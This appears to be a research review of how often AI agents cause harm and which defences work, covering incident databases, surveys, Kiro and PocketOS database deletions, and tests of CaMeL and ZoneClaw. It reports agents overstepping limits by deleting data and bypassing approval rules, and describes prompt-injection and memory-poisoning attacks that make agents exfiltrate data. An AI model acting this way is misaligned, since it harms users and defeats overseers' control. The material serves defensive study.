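Lebedel claims in *AI Agent Failures Are a Permissions Problem* that 43.4% of 3,607 AI agent failures came from agents doing more than they were asked. Lebedel took the figure from a public database, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. The post is on the website of StackOne, which sells software for limiting what agents can do.

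Of the database's 3,607 reports, 1,566 (43.4%) carry the label "overeagerness". The reports are complaints that people posted online, and the database's makers describe them as "not verified events". A language model applied the labels, and one report can have several. The second-largest group, "other misalignment", is almost the same size at 43.1% and contains whatever did not fit elsewhere.

Lebedel lists X among the sources of the 3,607 reports, but the published figures exclude posts from X. They also include only reports that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence. If overeagerness is easier to recognise than other failures, this filter would inflate its share.

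The sample also depends on who reports failures and where. Vaughan (2026), in *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration*, notes that people are more likely to report dramatic failures, and that nobody knows how many agent sessions went well. The remaining sources (GitHub issues, Hacker News and LessWrong) mostly attract programmers and people interested in AI. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that Reddit users described, gives a similar warning about its sample. The 43.4% figure may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when ordinary people let an agent handle their mail.

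Most of the reports describe limited damage. The classifier rated the damage as negligible in 40.7% of them, minor and recoverable in 38.1%, significant in 17.1%, and severe in 3.4%. These ratings cover all the reports, so they do not show how serious the incidents of overeager behavior were.

The database collects misbehaviour, so ordinary factual errors would mostly fall outside it. This could explain why none of the categories describes a model being factually wrong, which Lebedel finds striking. A language model classified 43.4% of a filtered set of public complaints about agents as involving overeagerness. Overeagerness is therefore a common complaint, but the figure doesn't show what share of agent failures it causes.

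The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) describes a separate collection of nearly 700 real-world cases, compiled by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In these cases, AI systems ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived people, and some deleted emails and files without permission. The collection is evidence that such failures happen repeatedly, but it does not measure how common they are.

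### Poor judgement or too much access

Lebedel and the database's makers draw different conclusions from the same reports. Lebedel argues that a stronger model doesn't fix overeagerness, because it may find more things to do that seem helpful, and that only limits on access reliably stop an agent. In a post also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the forum LessWrong, the makers blame training that rewards models more for finishing a task than for respecting safeguards. The reports cannot settle the disagreement, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder must have had both a reason to delete it and the ability to do so.

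Ying and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of its access by giving different models the same tools and the same incomplete summaries. In the ten new tasks, the violation rate ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for minimax-m2.7. Access was identical, so the difference must come from the models. In one task, hy4-preview asked for approval before suspending five user accounts, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended them at once.

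Newer models also make some mistakes less often, contrary to Lebedel's argument. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 replications, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 incidents that none of those five had reproduced in the main runs.

However, differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in harm in the five-model comparison, while differences between replications explained 75%. This suggests that switching from one current model to another would often reduce harm less than removing the hazard would. Judgement may still matter, because all five models may share the same blind spots.

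Other experiments kept the model fixed and changed what it could reach or damage. The Replit control did this by taking the live database out of the tests' reach. Wang and colleagues also tried limits outside the model, such as narrower credentials, lists of permitted actions and spending caps. With these limits, the five models caused harm in 2% to 5% of sessions. These sessions covered only some of the replications, including ones with attackers, so the reduction from the overall rates is not an exact measure of the benefit.

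A third factor is what the agent is told about its limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify unrequested actions on harmless tasks as a problem of authorisation rather than ability. Vaughan (2026) reports in another post that removing a statement about consent from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of such actions from 0% to 17.1% in their tests.

Restoring the rules eliminated violations in Ying and colleagues' ten tasks, but repeating the user's rule had only a modest effect in ROGUE-AI. A likely reason is that a reminder works only if the agent recognises when the rule applies. Ying and colleagues' rules named the forbidden action directly, but in many of the ROGUE-AI replications, the agent did not realise that an ordinary step, such as running tests, would break the rule.

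Both explanations are partly right, because judgement and information affect how often an agent goes wrong, while access determines what it can damage when it does. Limiting access works even when neither the agent nor its owner has noticed the hazard.

However, the limit has to cover every route to the same result. In *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, an agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its entire email client instead, during a conflict over keeping information confidential. Yue's agent deleted her mail by running commands, so removing a separate mail tool might not have stopped it either.

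## How the factors combine, and which ones the evidence supports

Broad access makes a mistake or an attack more costly, but an agent with broad access may never harm anyone. An attacker first has to reach the agent and get it to do something harmful, and the total damage depends on how many people run such agents. A simple model multiplies these conditions:

expected loss = installations × share an attacker can reach × share of those that can be compromised × loss per compromise

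Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their likelihood. Unmanaged adoption adds installations, and it probably also raises the likelihood of compromise and the loss from each one, because nobody with training checks the settings. Weak defaults can make an agent easier to reach and take over. Inherited permissions mainly raise the loss per compromise.

The two middle terms depend on the route an attacker takes. A stranger can send an email to nearly every agent that reads its user's inbox, but the best models now resist almost every attempt to hijack them that way. Far fewer agents have a gateway that accepts outside connections, but a stranger who finds one that requires no login controls the agent at once. A full estimate would therefore treat each route separately. The estimate for accidents is simpler and needs only the number of agents, how often they make serious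 mistakes and how much harm each mistake does.

Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected loss. Which factor matters most therefore depends on how much each term varies between users and how far anyone can reduce it. Both have to be measured, because the formula doesn't determine them.

### When weaknesses fall on the same users

Suppose there are 100,000 agents, half well protected and half poorly protected. The values below are invented, and the loss is in arbitrary units.

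| | Well-protected half | Poorly protected half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share an attacker can reach | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Share of those that can be compromised | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Loss per compromise | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected loss for 50,000 agents | 100 | 13,500 | |

The true total is 13,600, more than twice the 6,000 obtained by multiplying the averages (100,000 × 0.10 × 0.3 × 2). It is higher because the agents that are easiest to reach are also the easiest to compromise and lead to the largest losses when compromised. The poorly protected half accounts for 99% of the total.

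The same averages can also overstate the loss. The total would be only 2,400 if the agents that are easy to reach were hard to compromise and could cause only small losses, while the agents that are hard to reach were easy to compromise and could cause large ones.

Researchers measure the factors on different groups. Internet scans count reachable gateways, benchmarks test how often a model follows instructions in hostile text, and studies of unused permissions cover office workers. Multiplying these results would assume that the weaknesses are unrelated.

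Agents with exposed gateways may have more of the other risk factors, or fewer. A user who copies a setup script that opens the gateway may also accept the script's other risky settings. But some people rent a server to keep the agent away from their personal files, which reduces what an intruder can take while making the gateway easier to reach.

Even the simpler terms are uncertain for OpenClaw. CyberDesserts found 63,070 exposed instances in Censys data in March. That is about 13% of the half a million systems in one estimate of OpenClaw's use, or about 2% of the three million users in another. The share of exposed instances that attackers could compromise and the typical loss are even less certain.

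### One flaw in many identical agents

The model also leaves out how losses cluster. In the example, attackers can reach 9,000 of the poorly protected agents and compromise half of them on average. If each compromise is independent of the others, the total will rarely differ from 4,500 by more than 100.

Now suppose that all 9,000 run the same version of the same program, and there is a 50% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that works on all of them. The expected loss from these agents is still 13,500, but the actual loss is now either 27,000, if the attacker finds such a flaw, or zero.

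A shared flaw can also raise the expected loss. An attacker may need weeks to find a way into one installation, but can then use the same method on thousands of others with little extra work. If every owner ran different software, many installations would not be worth the effort of attacking.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Lovable, whose agent builds applications for its users. The agent wrote a login check with reversed logic that blocked legitimate users and admitted everyone else. The publishing process didn't catch the error, and more than 170 applications were published with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

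Lovable's agent is not a personal agent, but OpenClaw installations have as much in common with each other. CVE-2026-25253 affected every version before the fix, and many owners use the same few models and popular skills. Shared software also means that one fix can protect everyone, but only if every owner installs it.

### Autonomy in the Agent Incident Registry

Incident records could in principle show which factors lead to actual harm. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news stories. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

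They labelled a record as realised harm only if a real party suffered a consequence. A researcher's successful attack on a live product doesn't count unless it affected somebody. They also recorded how independently the agent acted in each event:

- An assistant acts while a user is asking it for something.
- An approval-gated copilot needs confirmation for an important step.
- A semi-autonomous agent takes several steps by itself within a task, like the Replit agent that deleted a database.
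- A fully autonomous agent runs continuously without a person checking each action, like a bot that chooses and publishes its own posts.

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action. The table shows how the share of records with realised harm rises with autonomy and how the records became public.

| Autonomy | Records | Realised harm | From attacks or accidents in actual use | From researchers' findings |
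|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 76 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 26 |

Kumar and colleagues reject the conclusion that a fully autonomous agent is more than six times as likely to cause harm as an assistant, and the table shows why. The harm figures mainly reflect who reported each case. Attacks and accidents in actual use usually become public because they hurt somebody. Researchers normally publish a flaw before it has hurt anyone, and only 3 of the researchers' 242 findings involved realised harm. Most of the assistant records come from researchers, while most of the fully autonomous ones come from actual use.

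The registry also can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many assistants and autonomous agents ran without trouble. The 32 harmful events could represent a high rate or a very low one.

Kumar and colleagues adjusted the figures for all 487 records in the catalogue to see how much the reporting route matters. They calculated what share of each autonomy group would involve realised harm if every group had the same mix of attacks, accidents and researchers' findings. The adjusted shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous agents, so the share no longer rises steadily with autonomy.

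However, the adjusted figures do not prove that autonomy is harmless. They include robots and other systems that the 336 records leave out, and the approval-gated figure depends on just three attacks and accidents. The adjustment could also hide a real effect. If autonomous agents cause more accidents, accidents will make up a larger share of their records, but the adjustment gives every group the same share.

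A few sources also have a large influence on the share of records with realised harm, which is 24% overall. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The registry can't be used to test the role of permissions, because the field for an agent's tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records. Public reports usually describe what an agent did but not what else it could have done. In 390 records, the sources also don't show whether any safeguard worked.

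The registry does confirm that harm can occur without an attacker. Of its 336 records, 81 involved realised harm, and 34 of those (42%) were accidents. In the catalogue behind the ROGUE-AI replications, 62 of 72 harmful incidents (86%) involved no attacker. The difference between the two percentages probably has more to do with how the two teams collected their cases than with the agents. Kumar and colleagues also count a whole attack campaign as one record, so hundreds of malicious skills can count the same as one deleted folder. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

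### The study of 695 incidents

In the November 2026 study that describes the Lovable case, Wang and colleagues examined how failures change when agents act with less supervision. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents and kept 695 in which a failure affected someone who used or encountered an agent. Their definition of an agent is broad and covers Amazon's Alexa, companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot as well as OpenClaw.

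Wang and colleagues classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person takes part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent leads and the person mostly delegates, approves or watches. They identified 12 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its task or a user being unable to undo its actions, and all 12 occurred at both levels. They conclude that reducing autonomy changes the form failures take but does not guarantee that they won't happen.

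One low-autonomy example of each kind would be enough to support that conclusion, but the counts suggest larger differences. In 54 of the high-autonomy incidents (22%), someone could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, compared with 6 of the low-autonomy ones (1%). Permissions that spread beyond their original purpose appeared in 12% of high-autonomy incidents and 4% of low-autonomy ones. Unclear sources of information were more common in low-autonomy incidents (41%) than in high-autonomy ones (17%).

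Wang and colleagues draw no inference from these differences because the collections contain only what journalists and others chose to report. The figure for late intervention also depends partly on how the categories are defined. A high-autonomy agent is one that works without a person at each step, so the person will have fewer chances to intervene. The team also checked 280 records it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that rate held for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents.

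Individual cases give better evidence about permissions than the totals do. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division assigned a bug to the company's coding agent, Kiro. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

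In another case, a coding agent in the Cursor editor was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS. It used an access token issued for managing web addresses, but the token also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent erased the company's main database and all its backups on the same service.

Neither agent could have done this damage with narrower permissions. The cases do not show how often broad permissions lead to harm, because a collection of incidents leaves out agents that had the same permissions and caused no harm.

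Wang and colleagues also argue that users' ability to see, stop and undo an agent's actions depends on the agent's setup as well as its model. The incidents they describe fit this view, but involve different models doing different tasks, so the study cannot separate the effect of the setup from that of the model.

### What OpenClaw users and developers report

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (October 2026) studied OpenClaw specifically in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* using more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and 358 issues tagged as security-related in OpenClaw's code repository. Two language models filtered the posts, and people checked the results. This left 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete security concern.

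Akhond and colleagues matched each concern to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software weaknesses. They found 521 weaknesses, since one report can describe several. Access problems were the largest group, with 184 (35.3%). Another 96 involved exposed data, 87 involved hostile or unchecked input, and 61 involved unsafe code such as malicious skills. The remaining 93 involved stored secrets, network settings, runaway resource use and poor monitoring.

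The 35.3% is a share of reported weaknesses, so it doesn't mean that a third of OpenClaw installations have an access problem. It also doesn't show that excess permissions are the leading cause of trouble, because the access group combines exposed gateways, weak logins, permissive defaults and agents that exceed their permissions. In one report from this group, a user wrote that OpenClaw had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The problems in the group need different fixes, since a stronger gateway password wouldn't stop those messages and narrower permissions wouldn't fix a missing login.

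The reports also mix personal experience with general warnings. One post mentions more than 900 exposed gateways, presumably a figure from the news rather than the writer's own finding. Akhond and colleagues treat all the reports as concerns, not confirmed vulnerabilities. They may also have missed many relevant posts. They checked 200 of the nearly 24,000 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant, but up to about 1.5% of the rejected posts could still have been relevant. That would be up to about 350 posts, more than twice as many as the study kept.

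The study offers limited evidence that weaknesses occur together. The Reddit posts describe an average of two weaknesses each, compared with about one for the repository issues. One post lists an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, passwords in plain text and missing logs. The poorly protected half in the example fares so badly because of this same combination. However, the researchers classified what the post said and did not inspect an installation, so the post is weak evidence that real users have all four problems at once.

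Akhond and colleagues also address whether OpenClaw's weaknesses are familiar security failures or come from how agents work. They regard problems with secrets, network settings, resources and monitoring, which make up 18% of the weaknesses, as conventional problems with established solutions. They consider problems with access, hostile input and unsafe code, which make up 64%, more closely tied to how agents work.

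This supports Trend Micro's view that much of the danger would remain even with good settings, but the division is debatable. Exposed gateways and weak logins count as access problems in the study, yet administrators have been fixing both for decades. Classifying them as conventional problems would reduce the 64%, though the published categories don't show by how much.

### The 76% and 17% incident rates

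Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of broad and narrow access. In the survey, 76% of organisations with "over-privileged" AI systems reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what the task required.

Teleport, which sells software that controls what people and AI agents can access, commissioned the survey. Eleven Market Research conducted it by telephone in December 2025, interviewing 205 people responsible for infrastructure security at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees. The respondents were in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

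The interviewers asked how an AI system's access compared with that of a human doing the same task, and 70% of respondents said the system had more. Pitts (2026), in *2026 Research*, splits this into 51% who said slightly more and 19% who said significantly more. The survey report describes the over-privileged group as having more access than "needed", which is a different comparison, because a system that scans every server for faults may need to read more than any one employee does.

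"Incident" appears to include suspected incidents. In the whole sample, 35% of organisations had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% only suspected one, for a total of 59%. If 70% of the sample had a rate of 76% and the other 30% had a rate of 17%, the overall rate would be 58%, close to that total. If suspected incidents are included, about two in five of the "incidents" are unconfirmed.

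The same calculation implies that the least-privilege group had about 61 organisations, of which around ten reported an incident. Even with so few organisations, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 59 percentage points. But the survey counts organisations that had at least one incident, not the number of incidents, so it doesn't support Teleport's statement that least privilege means "4.5x fewer incidents".

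Teleport's results also can't show that access caused the difference. Organisations that use AI heavily may give it more access and also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Other results fit this explanation. Financial companies had an incident rate of 84%, compared with 40% in retail, and Teleport suggests that industries with high incident rates are further ahead in adopting AI. Organisations confident in their AI deployments had a rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, though confidence is unlikely to cause incidents by itself. Teleport did not publish an analysis that controls for these differences together.

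Causation could also run the other way, since someone whose AI system has just broken a server is more likely to conclude that it had too much access. Teleport (2026) nevertheless claims in a press release headline that over-privileged systems "drive" higher incident rates, and Pitts writes on the company's blog that least privilege "can reduce" them.

The survey is also limited as evidence about personal agents because it covers AI in company infrastructure, such as systems that detect faults or check compliance. An OpenClaw agent running under its user's account usually has the same access as the user, so it might not count as over-privileged under the survey's wording, even if it had access to years of private mail in order to move one meeting. The result is consistent with the case for least privilege, but it does not measure the risk of permissions that an agent inherits from its user.

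### Adversa's ratings

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), published by the security company Adversa AI, rates 100 agents on how easily someone can compromise them ("attack surface"), how much damage could follow ("blast radius"), and how well their protections work ("defense controls"). These ratings resemble the terms of the loss model, but they are expert scores, not measured rates or losses.

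According to Neelou and colleagues, whether an agent executes tools explains 76% of the variance in blast radius. Blast radius is a score assigned by raters, so this means the raters gave higher damage scores to agents that can run tools. That judgement is sensible, but it would hold even if none of the 100 agents had ever harmed anyone. The claim that sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of 2.6 also appears to describe scores rather than observed losses.

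Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that only 17% of the credits agents received for their defences rest on public evidence, such as published research or code that others can inspect. The other 83% are hard for an outsider to check, which is another weakness of the defence scores.

Their ranking puts computer agents, which can use a whole operating system, among the most capable and least protected products. It rates 40% of all the agents as having a large attack surface and weak defences, and only 11% as having a large attack surface and strong defences. If accurate, this would mean that weaknesses do occur together in the same installations. However, the same team assigned both scores, so the team's overall impression of a product could have influenced both and made them agree more than they should.

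Their observations about real attacks may be more informative than the scores. They report that confirmed attacks are concentrated in add-ons, software packages and the platforms that agents run on, while most examples of hostile text causing agents to take harmful actions still come from laboratories. Attacks through text may be harder to notice, so the confirmed cases could understate how common they are. Neelou and colleagues similarly warn that a product's clean record may only mean that nobody has looked closely.

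### Which factors have the best support

The evidence is strongest for permissions, because Ying and colleagues, in *The Missing Boundary*, changed what an agent could do while keeping the rest of the situation the same. The Kiro and PocketOS cases show the same mechanism outside the laboratory. It is still unclear how much harm ordinary users suffer from agents that have more access than they need.

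Experiments such as the poisoning tests in *Your Agent, Their Asset* also provide evidence that lasting memory and third-party skills contribute to the risk, but they measure only what happens after an attacker's first step has succeeded.

The effect of weak defaults is harder to test, even though the settings are well documented. Owners who keep the defaults all have the same weaknesses, so comparing these owners doesn't show that effect. A researcher could compare incidents before and after OpenClaw tightened a setting, but none of these studies does so.

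Unmanaged adoption has the weakest evidence. An agent is plausibly more dangerous when nobody checks it, but testing this would require comparing managed and unmanaged agents that do similar work. Teleport's survey found that 43% of organisations had no formal controls on AI or only informal guidelines, but Teleport did not publish their incident rate separately. The 59% of organisations with a confirmed or suspected incident all had someone responsible for infrastructure security, so having such a person is evidently not enough to prevent incidents.

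| Factor | Best evidence | Type of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad permissions | Agents without the means for a forbidden action never completed it | Controlled simulation, supported by individual incidents | Partly true by definition; no measure of ordinary users' losses |
| Lasting memory and skills | Poisoned files raised attack success from about 25% to 64–74% | Experiment on a live agent | The attacker could already change the files |
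| Weak default settings | OpenClaw's default protections stopped 17% of attacks on average | Documentation and a laboratory test | The test combined all the protections |
| Internet exposure | 63,070 live instances in March 2026 | Internet scan | Shows which gateways respond, not how many attackers took over |
| High autonomy | Realised harm in 54% of fully autonomous records and 8% of assistant records, from Kumar and colleagues | Incident catalogue | The rise mostly follows how the records became public |
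| Unmanaged adoption | Widespread use of unapproved AI tools | Vendors' surveys and monitoring data | Mostly about other tools; no comparison with managed agents |
| Several weaknesses on one installation | Reddit posts with an average of two weaknesses each, from Akhond and colleagues | User reports | Nobody inspected the installations |
| Shared flaws | One error in more than 170 Lovable applications, from Wang and colleagues | Single incident | The applications were not personal agents |

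## What reduces the risk, and what it costs

A protection can lower the share of agents that attackers can reach, the share of those they can compromise, or the loss from each compromise. Most protections that experts recommend for personal agents lower the loss, usually by taking away something the agent could use to help its owner.

| Protection | Term it mainly lowers | What the user loses | Measured effect |
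|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machine or container | Loss per compromise | The agent's direct access to her files and programs | None found |
| Separate accounts for the agent | Loss per compromise | Help with her own mailbox, and replies from her address | None found |
| Short-lived tokens for one task | Loss per compromise | Unattended work after the token expires | None found |
| Intermediary that holds credentials | Loss per compromise | Time to set up each service | Small tests in which the agent could not find the key |
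| Limits on outgoing connections | Loss per compromise | Open web browsing | None found |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Share compromised, and harm from accidents | Speed and some overnight work | In one test, stopped most bad memory updates but also most good ones |
| Logs and a stop control | Loss per compromise | Little, apart from setup | None found |
| Separating instructions from data | Share compromised | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | Attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% on average |

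Isolation and accounts with limited permissions have protected other software for decades and may also work well for personal agents, but nobody appears to have tested how much each one helps on its own.

### A separate machine and separate accounts

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. It recommends that organisations wanting to try it use a separate physical machine or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system and disk), and give the agent its own accounts and access only to data that isn't sensitive.

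Running an agent in a virtual machine normally prevents a hijacked agent or a malicious skill from opening the tax returns on the owner's laptop or using the sessions in her browser. But it doesn't protect the accounts she connects to the agent. Zheng and colleagues overstate the protection when they say that a separate device or cloud machine creates an "effective air gap". An air-gapped machine has no network connection, and a personal agent needs one to reach her mail and usually its model.

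Some systems also discard the machine after use. VentureBeat describes Moltworker, Cloudflare's design for running OpenClaw in a small virtual machine that is deleted when the task ends. This should remove any malicious program left on the machine. But Moltworker keeps some data in separate storage, so a poisoned memory file could carry over to the next task.

Backups have the same weakness. Microsoft recommends saving the agent's working folder so that the owner can rebuild the system quickly, but a copy made after an attack may contain the attacker's instructions. The owner therefore needs a copy from before the attack. Microsoft also advises regularly checking the agent's saved instructions for rules the owner didn't add.

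Separate accounts limit what the agent can reach online. Users can give the agent its own email address, share one calendar with it and forward only the messages it needs. Services then record the agent's actions under its own name, and users can suspend its account without locking themselves out of theirs. But the agent can no longer sort their inboxes. Microsoft advises avoiding sensitive data altogether, which would rule out most of what people install a personal agent to do.

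### Tokens and credential intermediaries

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. Goel also recommends tokens that carry no more than the user's own rights, so that a company's agent can't fetch documents the employee couldn't open herself. This isn't enough for a personal agent, because the user's rights are far broader than most tasks require. The token has to be temporary and give less access than the user's account does, and the service has to offer such a token.

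Many agents still use permanent keys. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* finds no standard practice for protecting agents' credentials. It also reports that, for many development frameworks, programmers are instructed to store keys unencrypted in environment variables.

An intermediary lets the agent use a key without holding it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one for a healthcare company. The intermediary runs in a neighbouring container, where it adds the key to each of the agent's requests, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer. It can also limit the number and size of requests and where they go. An attacker who takes over the agent can still make requests through the intermediary, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

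In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested the intermediary that their company, Corvic AI, sells. Code in the agent's sandbox could make an authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers found no key in the sandbox's environment variables, the request headers or 12 common storage locations. The intermediary also didn't send the key to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 checks had the expected result.

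One misconfigured connection sent the key in the wrong part of the request, so the service refused the request. No key leaked, but a user may have to solve setup problems like this one.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the intermediary, on a scale up to 25. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but that for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are expert judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent that can't see the key to a mailbox can still delete the mail if the key allows it.

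Goel tested a simpler version of the idea by removing secrets from the agent's environment variables. Unsafe behaviour fell from ten runs out of ten to none, and the agent still completed every task. Other designs are less well tested. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a local intermediary and a plan for evaluating it. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends Gondolin, which shows the agent a placeholder and substitutes the real key only when a request leaves the virtual machine.

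### Limits on outgoing connections

A firewall can restrict an agent to a short list of destinations, such as its model provider and the user's mail and calendar services. A hijacked agent then can't upload the user's files to an attacker's server or hide stolen text in the address of an image it loads from that server. Microsoft recommends such a list and also suggests blocking risky sources of outside text, which would make the agent harder for attackers to reach.

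A list of allowed websites limits where the agent can connect, but not whom it can contact through those sites. If the list includes Gmail, the agent can still email a stolen document to anyone. The user therefore also needs a rule about new recipients, and the agent must not be able to change either control. The list makes the agent much less useful for comparing prices or researching a holiday, because a list that included every useful website would protect very little.

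### Approval, logs and a stop control

People get tired of frequent prompts, so asking for approval works best for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email to a stranger. Moving an email to the trash can usually be undone.

Written rules are a weak substitute for approval that the program enforces. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang and colleagues added rules such as "confirm before acting on external systems" to the agent's files. Attacks using poisoned memory still succeeded 55.0% of the time, down from 89.2%. For attacks using a malicious skill, the rate fell only from 88.5% to 75.4%.

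*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tests an approval layer for OpenClaw that requires a person's consent for actions of medium or higher risk. It measures the share of attack scenarios that the agent and the layer block, but not how often a busy owner would approve a dangerous action by mistake.

If an agent starts a harmful action, its owner needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the model. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* recommends a control that suspends the agent's identity and ends its processes while the user stays logged in. Suspending the agent separately is much easier if it has its own account. Summer Yue had no such control on her phone when her agent began deleting her email.

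A stop control helps only if someone notices the problem in time. It could have saved part of Yue's inbox, but probably not PocketOS's database, which an agent erased in about nine seconds. Logs help the owner find and repair damage only after it happens, and they should be stored where the agent can't edit them.

### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects the user even when hostile text fools a model. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which the model that reads strangers' text has no tools. Suppose a user asks her agent to find the plumber's invoice and email the amount to her accountant:

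1. A "privileged" model sees her request and a description of the available tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and sends it to the accountant.
2. CaMeL runs the program and stores the text of the invoice where the privileged model can't see it.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
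4. Before each action, CaMeL checks where the data came from and whether the security policy allows that use.

If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, it has no effect because the program has no such step. The invoice could still give a false amount. A policy can stop private data from going to the wrong person, but it can't verify that the plumber really charged €300.

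*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL prevented nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a common test of how well agents resist hostile text, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit but a larger downside. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. Giving every agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

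Most of the improvement came from two older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. People using the strongest models would therefore give up noticeable usefulness for a small measured gain in security, but their protection wouldn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

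One drawback of this design is that the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the design therefore can't handle tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data. For example, "Do what my accountant's email asks" is an ordinary request for a personal agent, but the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email.

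CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent read job applications from a database, a second summarised them and a third sent the summary to a colleague. A hostile instruction in the database ended up in the summary. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. OpenClaw can pass tasks to Claude Code, so a personal agent could have the same problem.

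The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents separately. None of the attacks succeeded against it, but it lowered success on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. They ran all these tests without security policies, so the results don't show how much policies would improve security or reduce task success.

Theoretical work has found other limits. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), labeling data by its source isn't always enough. Suppose a program sends one of two prepared replies, depending on what an email says. Neither reply contains text from the email, but the stranger who wrote the email still chose which reply the agent sent. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) concludes that neither CaMeL nor the related system FIDES offers a sound guarantee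 for the full range of programs that agents write and run.

### Tests of defences on OpenClaw

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It tests attacks in which a stranger's email or online post presents a false rule as useful information, such as a rule that messages should be copied to an extra address. The agent saves the rule during one task and follows it during a later one. The attackers never had access to the agent's own chat channel, unlike those in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. In six of the eight test conditions, an unprotected OpenClaw agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the false rule every time.

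The ZoneClaw defence divides the agent's memory into an unchangeable policy, trusted facts and unverified claims. One process reads outside content and can only record claims. Another checks each claim against the policy and the trusted facts before adding it to the trusted facts. The processes that plan and act never receive unverified claims.

The table shows the total results for Sonnet 4.6. The last column covers only the two copying attacks, because an agent misled about a source fails its task by definition.

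| Defence | Secret copies of emails | Secret copies of chats | Wrong source used | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 48 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Watcher (monitors changes to memory) | 8 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 48 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| ClawGuard (checks actions before they run) | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 44 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
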